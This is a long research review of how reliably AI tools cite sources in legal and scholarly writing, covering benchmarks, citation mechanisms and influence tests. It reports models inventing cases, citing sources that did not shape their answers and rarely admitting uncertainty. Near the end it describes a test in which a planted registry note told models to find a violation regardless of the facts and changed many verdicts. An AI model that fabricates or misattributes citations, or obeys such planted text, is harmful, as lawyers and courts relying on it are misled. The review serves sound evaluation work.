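None of these tests measures how often a citation from the current Westlaw or Lexis tools supports its sentence. Court records show only that failures still happen. *Farris* is one example, and *Commit or Abstain?* mentions another, in which a federal court reviewed filings in October 2026 and their author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

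A lawyer might care more about errors in the finished work than in the tool's raw output. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI (a RAG tool), with OpenAI's o1-preview (a reasoning model) or with no AI. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), which covered an early version of the paper, gives the number of students as 127. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and Vincent AI did so without adding hallucinations. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), a short news item, reports that the Vincent group's hallucination rate was roughly the same as that of students without AI, and that o1-preview introduced new hallucinations.

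This result is encouraging for RAG, but it doesn't show that Vincent AI's citations were reliable, because the students could have removed the tool's errors before finishing their documents. The trial also used a 2024 version of the tool, and practicing lawyers with less time might check its output less.

### An audit claim by claim

Yuan and Wang come closest to measuring what a lawyer would check by hand. L-MARS is their own open research system. It searches the web, has a model judge whether the results are good enough, and searches again if they are not, up to three times. They compared it with ordinary RAG, which searches once, and with a version that tries to replace broken links after drafting. All three used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, to answer 100 bar exam questions. The researchers then split the answers into claims and sorted them by what the cited source showed:

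| Outcome for each claim | One search | Repeated search | Search with link repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported (recall) | 10.9% | 23.7% | 23.4% |
| Partly supported | 2.2% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Source does not support it | 51.4% | 54.1% | 36.5% |
| Source invented or unreachable | 1.2% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| No citation | 34.3% | 13.2% | 36.6% |
| Precision (fully supported claims as a share of claims with a citation) | 16.5% | 27.3% | 37.0% |

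Repeated searching doubled the share of supported claims, but most claims still lacked support. The problem in the worked example occurred in practice with link repair, which dropped a citation when it found no replacement for the broken link. As a result, precision rose while recall stayed the same.

The three systems chose the right option on 69% to 76% of the questions, and the same model without any sources did so on 74%, probably because it knew much of this law from training. A correct answer is therefore no evidence that its citations are sound.

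Yuan and Wang's rates of unreachable sources, 1.2% and 2.4%, are not comparable to the 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found for commercial tools, although Yuan and Wang note that theirs are well below that range. Their rates cover only sources that were invented or would not open, while Magesh and colleagues also counted real sources that failed to support the answer. In the L-MARS audit, more than half of all claims from both systems cited real sources that failed to support them.

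The low support rates are also a poor guide to legal research in general. Bar exam questions ask how a rule applies to invented facts, which few web pages will cover, and the researchers had switched off the system's case-law search. On 50 questions about recent changes in the law, which an official page usually answers, ordinary RAG reached an F1 score of 0.75, against 0.13 on the bar exam. The same model using its own built-in web search scored only 0.22 on those 50 questions, although it answered just as many correctly. Most of its links led to pages that did not support the claim. The scores varied greatly with the kind of question and the way the system attached its citations, so a single rate for "AI citations" would mean very little.

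### How often models invent cases

Many people draft legal documents with a general chatbot and no legal database. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The definition was the same throughout, so the rates are comparable, and newer models were not always better. The rates are a minimum for citations that fail to support the text, because the researchers did not check whether the real cases supported it.

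Checking has also become harder because newer models cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. The GPT-3.5 models mostly chose landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 citations in other documents, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105.

The results in *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) seem far worse. The researchers described situations from 1,000 real US judgments to 21 models, without retrieval, and asked for the relevant authorities. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. This is an F1 score against the list of authorities the court cited, so a real and relevant case counts as a miss if the judge did not cite it. The score therefore does not mean that 93% of the model's citations were invented. Some of the lists have more than a dozen entries, and the researchers normally limited answers to 400 tokens (word fragments), which makes a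 high score even harder to reach.

The benchmark's "misleading answer rate" is just as easy to misread, because it covers only answers that scored 40 or less. It is the share of those answers that named a specific case or citation instead of admitting uncertainty. The rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models, which shows that models rarely hold back when they don't know. Telling models to admit uncertainty cut the rate for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 100% to 63%, but it still almost never found the right citations.

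Chen and colleagues also conclude that models are better at checking citations than at producing them, because scores for detecting errors in a given citation ranged from about 41 to 76. The scoring rules weaken this conclusion. A model earned two points out of five for claiming an error in a correct citation, and two for detecting a real error without fixing it. A model that always reported an error and never corrected it would have scored 40, and 16 of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48. The models did better on a separate task, checking whether a cited case was the right one.

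### References outside law

Scholarly citations can fail in the same five ways, except that the equivalent of an overruling is a retraction or a corrected version. The failure rates for legal citations do not apply to scholarly ones, because the documents, questions and search tools differ.

General chat systems offer a rough comparison. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) collected 1,517 references in July 2025 from nine systems' answers to 30 general-knowledge questions about sports, politics, geography, science and literature. One researcher rated each reference from 1 to 4 on how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was, then settled the ratings with a colleague. References that did not exist or would not open received the lowest rating for relevance and accuracy.

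ChatGPT and Claude averaged about 15.5 points out of 20, and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS averaged 11.65. Average relevance ranged from 3.52 for Claude to 2.03 for Qwen. These scores rate the sources themselves, so a recent page from a respected publisher on the right topic would score well even if it did not contain the fact in the sentence that cited it. A scholar checking an AI-written literature review would still have to open each paper and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

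## How does a system attach a source to a phrase?

How a system links a phrase to its source affects how much of the comparison between the two can be automated. A link can come with up to three guarantees. The first is that it resolves, meaning it leads to a real document or a real place in one. The second is that a quotation is verbatim, meaning its exact words appear in the source. The third and strongest would be that the source supports the claim. A simple program can check the first by looking up an identifier and the second by searching for the quoted words. Checking support takes judgment, from a person or from a model that can itself be wrong.

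### Markers the model writes as it goes

Most systems find their sources before the model writes. Schreieder and colleagues put 58% of the published approaches that use outside evidence in this group, while 18% look for evidence only after the text exists. The usual way to get links when the sources are already in the prompt is to have the model write citation markers along with its answer. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, sets out the steps:

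1. The developer gives each source a short ID and, for finer links, numbers its lines.
2. The prompt tells the model to put a marker with the right ID after each statement that a source supports, and never to invent an ID.
3. A small program finds the markers in the output and turns them into links.

For the tenant example, the result would be "A tenant must give written notice within 30 days (A), and a court may excuse late notice (B)." Both links work, but a reader would learn that B has a condition only by opening B and reading to the end of the sentence.

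OpenAI recommends citing blocks, such as one paragraph of a contract, because whole documents are imprecise and line ranges are harder for the model. Wang and colleagues similarly found that citation quality peaked at about a paragraph.

This method alone doesn't guarantee that a marker points to a real source, because the model generates the markers as text. The sample program in OpenAI's guide accepts any ID in the right format. To ensure that every link resolves, a developer must also check the IDs against the list of sources the search returned.

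IDs can often go wrong. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang et al., 2026) tested several systems on the same 185 legal questions, with the same open model and citation instruction. A single call to the model reached the right conclusion on 57% of the questions, but only 38% of its answers had both the right conclusion and working citations. Often the model had just used the wrong brackets. In another design, a research step listed the relevant rules and a writing step then drafted the answer. Its score fell from 58% to 22% when working citations were also required, because the research step had made up labels for legal doctrines and the writing step cited them in correctly formatted markers. Stronger models follow the citation format more reliably, so the problem is probably smaller in current commercial tools.

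### Positions the provider returns

Some model providers handle the markers themselves. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that lets a developer send documents along with a question. Anthropic's software splits the documents into sentences, and the model cites these in a fixed internal format. The software then copies the cited words from the document and returns them with their position. In the documentation's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The phrase "the grass is green" in the answer has a citation to characters 0 to 20.

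Because software copies the passage, the model cannot misquote it. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic promised that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents supplied. That promise does not cover whether the passage supports the statement. A statement may also get no citation, so Anthropic tells developers who extract a list of values to check that each has one. For PDFs, a citation locates the passage only by page number, and the model cannot cite a scanned document that has no extractable text, which may exclude some older court files.

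Splitting by sentence works in the tenant example because the rule and its condition are in the same sentence. The citation would return all of "Late notice may be excused only where the landlord already knew of the defect." If the judge had put the condition in a separate sentence, the model could have cited the rule without the condition.

Only some providers give positions in the source. OpenAI's web search returns the address and title of each page it cites, with start and end positions in the model's answer, so a program can tell which phrase to turn into a link but not which part of the page to open. xAI's documentation describes annotations that only list the sources encountered during a search, without positions in the source or the answer.

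### Quotations chosen before the writing

A system can also choose its evidence first and write only from that. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch et al., 2024) splits the work into three steps. The model first copies out the source passages it will use, which may be shorter than a sentence. It then sorts them into groups, one for each sentence of the answer. Finally, it writes the sentences one at a time, each from its own group. Each group becomes the citation for its sentence, so the system doesn't have to match sentences to sources afterward.

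The researchers tested this on long answers to questions, using a Gemini model from 2023. An automated check found support for 89% of the sentences in the best version, compared with 50% when the same model wrote ordinary citation markers, which it left off more than a quarter of the sentences. The cited text also fell from about 2,150 word fragments per sentence to 48, and the researchers report that this cut the effort of fact-checking by more than half. The method did worse on summaries of several news articles, with support for 73% to 80% of sentences compared with 89% for ordinary markers. The markers had an advantage there because they cited whole articles, which are more likely to contain the support somewhere.

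The tenant sentence depends on how much of B's sentence the model copies in the first step. If it copies the whole sentence, the condition is available to the model when it writes and to the reader afterwards. The model could still leave the condition out of its own sentence, but the reader would be able to find it in the highlighted quotation. If the model copies only "Late notice may be excused", the condition is already missing when it starts writing, and the reader won't find it in the quotation either.

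Models don't always copy accurately when asked to quote. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026), every quotation was verbatim in only 60% of a model's responses before further training, and in 70% to 73% afterward. Many such failures are harmless. In *TenetBench* (2026), a model judged other models' answers against codes of professional ethics and quoted the offending words. An exact search found only 62% of its 1,343 quotations in the answers, mostly because the judge had left out formatting symbols. Ignoring formatting and allowing shortened or reordered quotations raised the figure to 94%. The remaining 85 quotations did not occur in the answers at all.

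Software can deal with misquotation in two ways. Slobodkin and colleagues searched the sources for each passage and dropped any they could not find. The other way is to prevent misquotation while the model writes, using constrained decoding. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), a program tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document ID or a quotation. Inside a quotation, the program lets the model pick only word fragments that continue a string found in the chosen document. This ensures that the quoted words appear in the document, but the model can still pick an irrelevant passage or end the quotation before a qualifier such as "only".

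The strictest method is to return only passages copied from the sources. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) does this to answer questions about research papers. Copying removes the risk of a bad paraphrase, but a lawyer would still need to check whose view a passage gives and write the paragraph.

### Values filled in from data

When text mostly reports values from a table or database, such as names, dates and sums of money, the model can leave blanks for software to fill. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes one version, called SymGen. The model receives the data with a name for each field and writes the field's name wherever a value belongs. In a report on a basketball game, for example, it writes a reference to the visiting team's city, and a program replaces the reference with "Portland". A reader who hovers over a value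 sees which field it came from.

The inserted value is always an exact copy, but the model can refer to the wrong field, and the words around the value are ordinary generated text, which may be false. Three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 games and judged more than 99.5% of them correct. Searching finished summaries for matching values, without using the model, linked only 35% to 46% of values correctly, presumably because the same small numbers appear many times in a table of basketball statistics. Any tool that links text to sources by matching strings risks similar errors.

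The researchers also tested whether the links help people check summaries. They recruited 60 participants online and gave each four game summaries, two with the hover links and two without. In some summaries, the researchers planted an error by switching one reference to a different field whose value was within two of the original. Participants had to decide whether each summary was right, and earned a reward for correct decisions. With the links, they decided 20% faster on average, felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier, but they were no better at finding the errors.

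The links saved time without reducing accuracy, and 83% of the participants agreed that the links made checking easier. But they did not help people catch more of the planted errors, even though hovering over an error should have shown the field that the number really came from. Participants also became slightly more confident, while their accuracy stayed the same.

SymGen works where the facts are already stored in fields. For example, a property manager's database might have a field for the notice period, and software could copy "30" from it into a letter. A database is unlikely to have a field that would supply a statement such as "a court may excuse late notice".

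### Figures computed by code

Scholars often write phrases that depend on data without quoting it, such as "the highest" or "growing". Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents*, link such phrases to their data by replacing them with small pieces of code. They use Fluid, an open-source programming language that records which data each result depends on. In their example article, hovering over "does not further improve" highlights the relevant cells of the results table. If the data changed, the phrase could change to "further improves". This is close to what database researchers call why-provenance, because it shows the data behind a statement even when no value was copied.

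Few authors would write this code by hand, so the researchers built a tool that writes most of it. One model call suggests phrases that code could compute. When the author picks one, another call writes a Fluid expression for it. The tool runs the expression and compares the result with the phrase. If they differ, or the code fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. The author then hovers over the new link to check whether it highlights sensible data, and accepts or rejects it. A mismatch that persists can also be useful, because it may mean the author's sentence was wrong.

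The researchers tested the tool with GPT-4o, now an old model, on tables and descriptions from scientific articles. It wrote a correct expression for 75% of the phrases when it was given the phrase it had to reproduce, and for 57% when it was not. It did best on highest and lowest values (97% correct) and failed on every ranking.

Fluid guarantees that the highlighted data produced the phrase, but the expression may still be the wrong one. In one case, the text was about the LSTM model but the expression looked up LSTM2. To find such errors, the researchers changed the data and checked whether the results changed as they should. Of the 300 test runs, 121 contained at least one error of this kind, although 42 of those succeeded in the end. The tool does not yet run these tests for authors, so they have to notice a wrong row themselves.

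The method also covers only part of a sentence. In the example article, the code behind "significantly better accuracies" computes "better" by comparing two numbers. "Significantly" remains ordinary text, and a reviewer may well care more about that word.

### Matching finished text to sources

The methods so far make the link before or during the writing. A system can also take finished text, including text that a person wrote, and look for sources afterwards. It splits the text into claims, searches for passages that might bear on each claim, and decides whether any of them fits. It can make that decision in several ways:

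- **Similarity.** The system compares vectors, as in search by meaning, and links the closest passage. This is cheap, but it measures whether two texts are about the same thing. "May be excused" and "may not be excused" can score as near neighbors.
- **Entailment.** A model trained for the purpose decides whether the claim follows from the passage. *VeriCite* (2025) discards any statement that fails this test.
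- **A general model's judgment.** A language model reads the claim and the passage and gives a verdict, following written instructions.

A system can combine these with exact checks. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) mechanically compares exact claims, such as a stored sum of money, with the source. A model judges the claims that need interpretation, using only the claim and the cited passage. The system rejects any claim whose source it cannot retrieve.

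The first step produces two claims from the tenant sentence, and the important one is "a court may excuse late notice". A similarity method would link it to B with a high score. An entailment model might well accept it too, since B does imply that a court may excuse late notice in some cases. A general model's verdict depends on its instructions. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), the judge must answer "No" if a statement contradicts the document or adds a detail the document does not contain. The tenant claim does neither, so it would probably pass.

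Extra rules don't necessarily help. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a program accepts a verdict of "supported" only if the judge also reports that the evidence covers what the claim asserts, and rates at least one passage as supporting it with a confidence of 0.6 or more. B covers everything the claim asserts. The trouble is that the claim does not cover everything in B. (Another of the program's rules would be useful in law. If the claim contains a phrase such as "said" or "according to", a second call to the model checks whether the passages establish who said it.)

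Matching would therefore expose the missing condition only if it were designed to check for one. Designers could instruct the judge to check whether the claim leaves out a condition, or they could have the system match claims in both directions, as PaperTrail does. Choosing quotations first would show the reader the condition if the quotation were long enough to include it. With markers written along with the text, the reader would have to open B and find the condition.

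*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during and after writing on four datasets, nearly always with the same small Llama model. Human raters found every claim properly supported in 78% of outputs with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations written along with the text. They found citations that were invented or came from outside the reference collection in 37% and 41% of outputs, respectively. These are averages over quite different techniques, so they don't isolate the effect of timing. Giving the model retrieved documents made a bigger difference, raising the correctness score for citations written with the text from 27% to 77% on one fact-checking dataset.

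These scores also cannot show whether a passage found after the text was generated influenced that text. Showing influence would take a different test, such as removing the passage and running the model again.

### What the methods can guarantee

| Method | Verbatim quotation | Working link | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers written by the model | No | Only if software checks the IDs | No |
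| Positions from the provider | Yes, where software copies the passage | Yes, to the documents supplied | No |
| Quotations chosen first | Yes, with a search or constrained decoding | Yes, with the same checks | No, once the model rewrites the quotation |
| Values filled in from data | Yes, for the values | Yes, if the field exists | No, because the other words may be false |
| Figures computed by code | Not applicable | Yes, to the data the code used | Only if the code computes what the sentence means |
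| Matching after the writing | Yes, if the system displays the stored passage | Yes, to the collection searched | No, the verdict is an estimate |

The last column has no plain "yes" because no mechanical test can settle whether a paraphrase means the same as its source. A vendor that promises "verified citations" may well be promising only that the links work, as LexisNexis was.

### Auditing a legal answer claim by claim

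GANDR, which Qian and colleagues published in September 2026, combines markers written by the model with a check of each claim. A "Drafter" receives a legal question and eight retrieved passages. It writes an answer in five labeled blocks (conclusion, rule, explanation, application and conclusion) and cites a passage after every claim in the explanation and application. A "Critic" then splits these two blocks into claims and labels each one as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. The Critic runs on the same underlying model but receives only what a human checker would see, not the Drafter's reasoning.

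In an example about a marketing agreement, the draft claims that "either party may terminate for material breach". The cited clause mentions breach but doesn't specify "either party", so the audit marks the claim as partly supported, which is the kind of label the tenant claim needs.

GANDR answered 70.8% of the 185 questions correctly with working citations, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative. The audit does not explain this lead, because the system accepts any correctly formatted draft, whatever the audit finds, and it accepted the first draft in 98.6% of runs. The lead probably comes from the Drafter's instructions, and it shrank to about three points with GPT-5.4. When the researchers required 95% of a draft's claims to pass the audit, the system kept rewriting its drafts and made them worse, and the score fell to 48.1%.

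Whether the labels are right matters more to a lawyer. Two law-trained annotators, both collaborators of the researchers, labeled 148 claims without seeing the audit's verdicts and agreed on 131. Among those 131, the annotators also questioned 80% of the claims the audit flagged, and the audit flagged 88% of the claims they questioned. But it was poor at telling the three kinds of problem apart, and its exact label matched theirs only 46% of the time.

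These rates work out to 77 correct flags, 19 false alarms and 11 misses. The audit passed only 35 of the 131 claims as supported, and 11 of those, nearly a third, had a problem. The 88% catch rate is also likely to be lower in ordinary use. The researchers picked equal numbers of claims for each of the four labels, which left few passed claims in the sample, and misses occur only among passed claims. A lawyer could reasonably use such an audit to decide what to read first, but skipping the claims it passes would be risky.

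Claims that something is absent are especially hard to attach to a source, because no single clause can show that a contract omits a subject. The question about the marketing agreement was whether it addressed ownership of intellectual property, and the draft's answer was no. The audit marked this answer as unsupported because the cited clause was about revenue sharing.

### Following references from rule to rule

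An audit compares claims only with the passages that the search found, so it cannot detect a condition in a document that the search missed. Legal texts often put a clause's conditions elsewhere. The sample contract in OpenAI's guide requires 30 days' written notice "unless superseded by a customer-specific addendum". A reader who follows a perfect citation to that line won't learn what the addendum says.

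*Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, May 2026) describes RefWalk, a system that follows references between articles in regulations. The paper uses 12 Korean regulatory documents, mostly on publicly funded research, ranging from statutes to a practitioner's manual. A program first uses the regulations' standard phrases to map which article refers to which. For example, "As prescribed by the Presidential Decree" creates a link from the statute to the decree. When a question comes in, RefWalk searches as usual, adds the articles one reference away from the results, and ranks them all again. The model must then write its answer as a list of rules and put every claim under the rule it comes from.

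For the test, a language model expanded 56 official frequently asked questions into 231 questions of varying difficulty. RefWalk's top ten results included every needed article for 45.9% of the questions, compared with 39.0% for a standard search with a second ranking step. Ju and Lee built the answer key partly by following the same kinds of reference that RefWalk follows, which may favor their method.

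Filing claims under rules improved the citations. With a mid-sized Qwen model, 68% of the rules that RefWalk cited were in the answer key, compared with 57% when the model could write freely from the same search results and 52% for an ordinary RAG system. However, RefWalk missed a few more rules. Part of the benefit seems to come from citing less, because the advantage over ordinary RAG shrank to three points when both systems received all the correct articles mixed with closely related wrong ones. A claim filed under a rule can also still be false. RefWalk's claims scored only 43% for precision, with half credit for partial matches, although some of the unmatched claims may have been correct statements that the answer key left out.

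Following references matters less where the rules are simpler. On 100 questions about US health privacy rules, which have few layers, every method found at least 90% of the relevant provisions. On the Korean regulations, RefWalk found the complete set of articles for 90% of the simple lookups and 10.5% of the hardest questions, which combined a condition with complications such as a reference to another document. A plain search by meaning found the complete set for about half as many of the hardest questions.

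## Does a cited source show what shaped the text?

A model may answer from training and then cite a retrieved document that agrees, as in the example of Germany's capital. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Checking whether the document supports the answer does not reveal it, so researchers change the sources and run the model again.

### Answers from memory with citations attached

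Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model built for RAG. They took a short phrase that the model had written with a citation, added it to a different document, and asked the question again. If the new answer repeated the phrase, they checked which document it cited. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was a random one, and 57% of the time when it was a retrieved document that the first answer had not cited.

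Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and counted every case, whether or not the phrase reappeared. The citation moved to the altered document for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better.

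These results show that models choose some citations by matching words. The answers may still have come from the article about Ledger, which was in the prompt both times, rather than from memory. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the model may have been following instructions, because it was told to answer from the passages and the altered passage now contained the words.

A more direct test is to change the facts. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced a number, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages. A model that then reports the false number must have used the passages, while one that repeats the original presumably relied on memory. When the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of those passages. When asked about the first iPhone, it gave the passages' false release date of 1967.

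Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the researchers could classify came from memory. The rate depends on how wrong the false date is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% for dates moved by two to five years and 16.3% for dates moved by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date is arguably good behavior, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate. Larger Qwen models tended to rely on memory more, but the largest tested had only about 15 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the trend continues in current commercial models.

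The four larger models gave citations for 89% to 100% of their answers from memory. Each of these citations contradicted its sentence, because the original date was no longer in any passage. A standard entailment model, given the altered passages, was no better than chance at telling these answers from the others, so it must have failed to detect plain contradictions. Abbas and colleagues instead explain the result by suggesting that a model answering from memory cites a source that agrees with it. That explanation fits ordinary use better, where memory and source usually agree and even a perfect support check could not tell which one the model used.

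That a model can state a fact without documents is also weak evidence that it wrote from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could give 220 of the original answers without documents, but when given the altered passages, it followed them in 191 of those cases.

### Removing a source

A removal test measures how much an answer depends on a document. The researcher deletes document *d* from the prompt and calculates how much less likely the model becomes to give its original answer:

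influence of *d* = log *p*(answer | all documents) − log *p*(answer | all documents except *d*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. A score near zero means that removing the document made almost no difference. Researchers call this a leave-one-out score.

The test can fail badly when two sources say the same thing. Suppose that the search also finds two later judgments, C and D, and that both say a court may excuse late notice only if the landlord already knew of the defect. The model's answer repeats this rule. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the results might be:

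| Judgments in the prompt | Probability of the answer | Influence of what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.60 | – |
| D only | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| C only | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 1.79 |

Removing either judgment alone barely changes the probability of the answer, because the model can still use the other. Together, the two judgments raise that probability sixfold. The leave-one-out scores correctly show that neither judgment is necessary when the other is present, but they don't show that the answer is independent of both.

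Long documents often repeat the same fact. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark of questions about long PDFs and found that about one in five required a fact that also appeared outside the listed location. In one report, the same survey result appeared in a chart and a sentence on page 7 and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. They then tested four models on questions with such copies. The models kept 76% to 94% of their correct answers when only the listed location was covered, but 20% to 53% when every copy they had found was covered. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, but the difference was large for all four. Legal collections probably repeat facts even more, since judgments quote statutes and each other.

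Removing several sources at once addresses part of the problem. The most thorough method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. A document's Shapley value is the amount it raises the log probability when documents are added to the prompt one at a time, averaged over every possible order. C adds 1.77 if it comes first and 0.03 if it comes second, for an average of 0.90. D averages 0.89, and the two scores add up to the joint influence of 1.79. Documents that contribute equally receive equal credit, which *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) lists among the method's defining properties.

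The full calculation grows quickly with the number of documents, because ten documents can form 1,024 combinations. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that it is feasible only for small numbers of documents. ContextCite, which takes less computation, removes random groups of passages and fits a simple model to the results. When Yuan and colleagues ran it on their documents, a passage with a copy elsewhere scored about a third as high as a passage without one. All the copies together scored about as high as a single passage without copies. A low score can therefore mean that a passage shared the credit with its copies.

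None of these methods can show which copy the model used. If C and D state the same rule, removing one or both shows only whether the answer depends on the rule being there. That is enough for many purposes, so one could group the passages that state the same rule and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues had a model find the copies. Covering those copies left 32% to 38% of answers correct in three models, compared with 20% to 24% when they covered the copies they had identified in advance.

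### ProvenAI's three measures

Faizan and Alharthi built ProvenAI to measure correctness, citation and influence separately. It checks whether the answer matches the benchmark's answer, whether the cited titles match the documents the benchmark lists as evidence, and whether removing each document changes the output. On 7,405 questions that each require facts from more than one document, the system answered 53.53% correctly. Its citations scored 71.55% on average, on a measure that combines precision and recall.

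The system therefore often cited the right documents but got the answer wrong, although simple text matching may have marked some correct answers as wrong. The citation score compares only titles, so it doesn't measure whether a document supports the sentence that cites it.

The researchers did not measure influence in the full test, where doing so would have required 11 runs per question. Their only evidence that uncited documents shape answers is one example about Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood, in which seven uncited documents appeared to influence the answer. They suggest that passages about other American filmmakers made the model more likely to call both men American, but they did not test this.

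ProvenAI's influence score is also cruder than the formula above. The software did not provide probabilities, so ProvenAI generates a new answer after each removal and compares that answer's words (80% of the score) and citations (20%) with the original's. Rewording therefore raises the score even when the meaning stays the same. Redundancy can cause the opposite error, a score that is too low. ProvenAI labels a cited document with a low score a "hallucinated citation", and judgment C could easily receive that label even though it supports the answer and the answer depends on its content.

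### Naming a legal authority without depending on it

Legal reasoning normally names the rule behind a conclusion. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether a model's conclusion depends on the authority it names. They used no retrieval. Instead, they kept the documents the same, changed the authority in the prompt, and checked whether the verdict changed. They did this with four legal datasets:

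- **Human rights cases.** The model read the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and decided whether the state had violated Article 8 (private and family life). The researchers then asked about Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment).
- **US Supreme Court opinions.** The model decided whether an opinion was mainly about criminal procedure, and then whether it was mainly about economic activity.
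- **Non-disclosure agreements.** The model decided whether a contract contained one obligation, and then a different one.
- **Precedents.** The model read an excerpt from a US judgment and chose which of five holdings belonged in it. The researchers then replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and left everything else unchanged.

The prompt told the models to name the authority they relied on, and they named the right one in 67% to 100% of their answers. The verdict changed much less often:

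| Model | Human rights | Supreme Court | Contracts | Precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 43% | 43% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31% | 30% | 48% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 33% | 50% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 54% | 48% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37% | 60% | 43% | 8% |
| Legal-Δ-14B (trained for legal reasoning) | 33% | 70% | 43% | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 77% | not tested | not tested |

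With only about 30 cases per cell, most differences between models could be due to chance. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen3-8B on the human rights cases runs from 15% to 52%.

An unchanged verdict is often correct, since a state may have violated neither article. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also tested the models on cases where the two questions have different right answers, so a perfect model would change its verdict every time. The models changed their verdicts in 21% to 53% of the human rights cases, 33% to 67% of the Supreme Court cases and 50% to 67% of the contract cases.

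Even these results don't measure how often a model ignored the authority, because ordinary mistakes also lower them. A model that considered the authority every time but answered each question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would change its verdict in only 68% of cases. Random variation can also change verdicts independently of the authority. Merely rewording the question about Article 8 changed 14% to 23% of the verdicts.

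Only the precedent test leaves the question unchanged. Its low rates may be weaker evidence against the models than they appear, because the rest of the excerpt may contain enough to identify the holding. A good lawyer could probably choose correctly with the case name blacked out. The result shows that the models rarely needed the name, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a model ignored the precedent or found the same information elsewhere.

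The researchers also tried to find out when each model settled on a verdict by reading its internal state at the end of every sentence. In the human rights cases, no model did so before naming the authority. This result isn't very informative, because the models usually repeated the authority from the prompt in their first sentence. The study's firmest result is that models name the authority almost every time, whether or not it affects the verdict, so a reader can't infer much from its presence.

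A separate test shows that text can shape a verdict even if it isn't a legal authority. The researchers added a fake registry note to the human rights cases that instructed the model to find a violation regardless of the facts. Five models found a violation in 73% to 96% of cases. They would have done so in many of those cases without the note, but it changed 19% to 41% of the verdicts.

### Choosing passages by their influence

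Influence scores can also help a system choose what to show the model. In *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA*, Elganayni and Saleh (2026) used 1,116 questions about European human rights law, each with an answer that cites specific paragraphs of judgments. They removed passages from the prompt, one or two at a time, and estimated how much each had influenced the answer. They then trained a small model to predict these scores from the question and the passage. For each new question, this model re-ranked the 50 passages that the search found, and the ten highest-ranked went into the prompt.

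| Automatic score | Mistral-7B, before → after | Llama-3-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Cited sentences that their sources support | 74.8% → 79.8% | 72.8% → 75.5% |
| Match in meaning with the reference citations | 54.7% → 61.3% | 50.3% → 56.0% |
| Exact match with the reference paragraphs (F1) | 8.9% → 9.4% | 9.9% → 10.3% |

An ordinary re-ranking model without the influence training achieved a third to just over half of these gains in support. The influence scores therefore contained information about which passages would support an answer, even though the training did not use the reference citations. But the exact-match scores remained very low, and no lawyer graded the answers.

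One question was how to decide what electronic data the prosecution must disclose, and why the defense should help set the criteria. The original search returned eight passages about the media and freedom of expression, apparently because they shared words such as "criteria" and "disclosure" with the question. The answer then presented factors from media law as if they governed criminal trials. After re-ranking, the answer opened with the right case and principle. Elganayni and Saleh write that the re-ranker corrected the problem entirely, but the new answer still includes a passage about removing search-engine results, which has no obvious place in a criminal trial.

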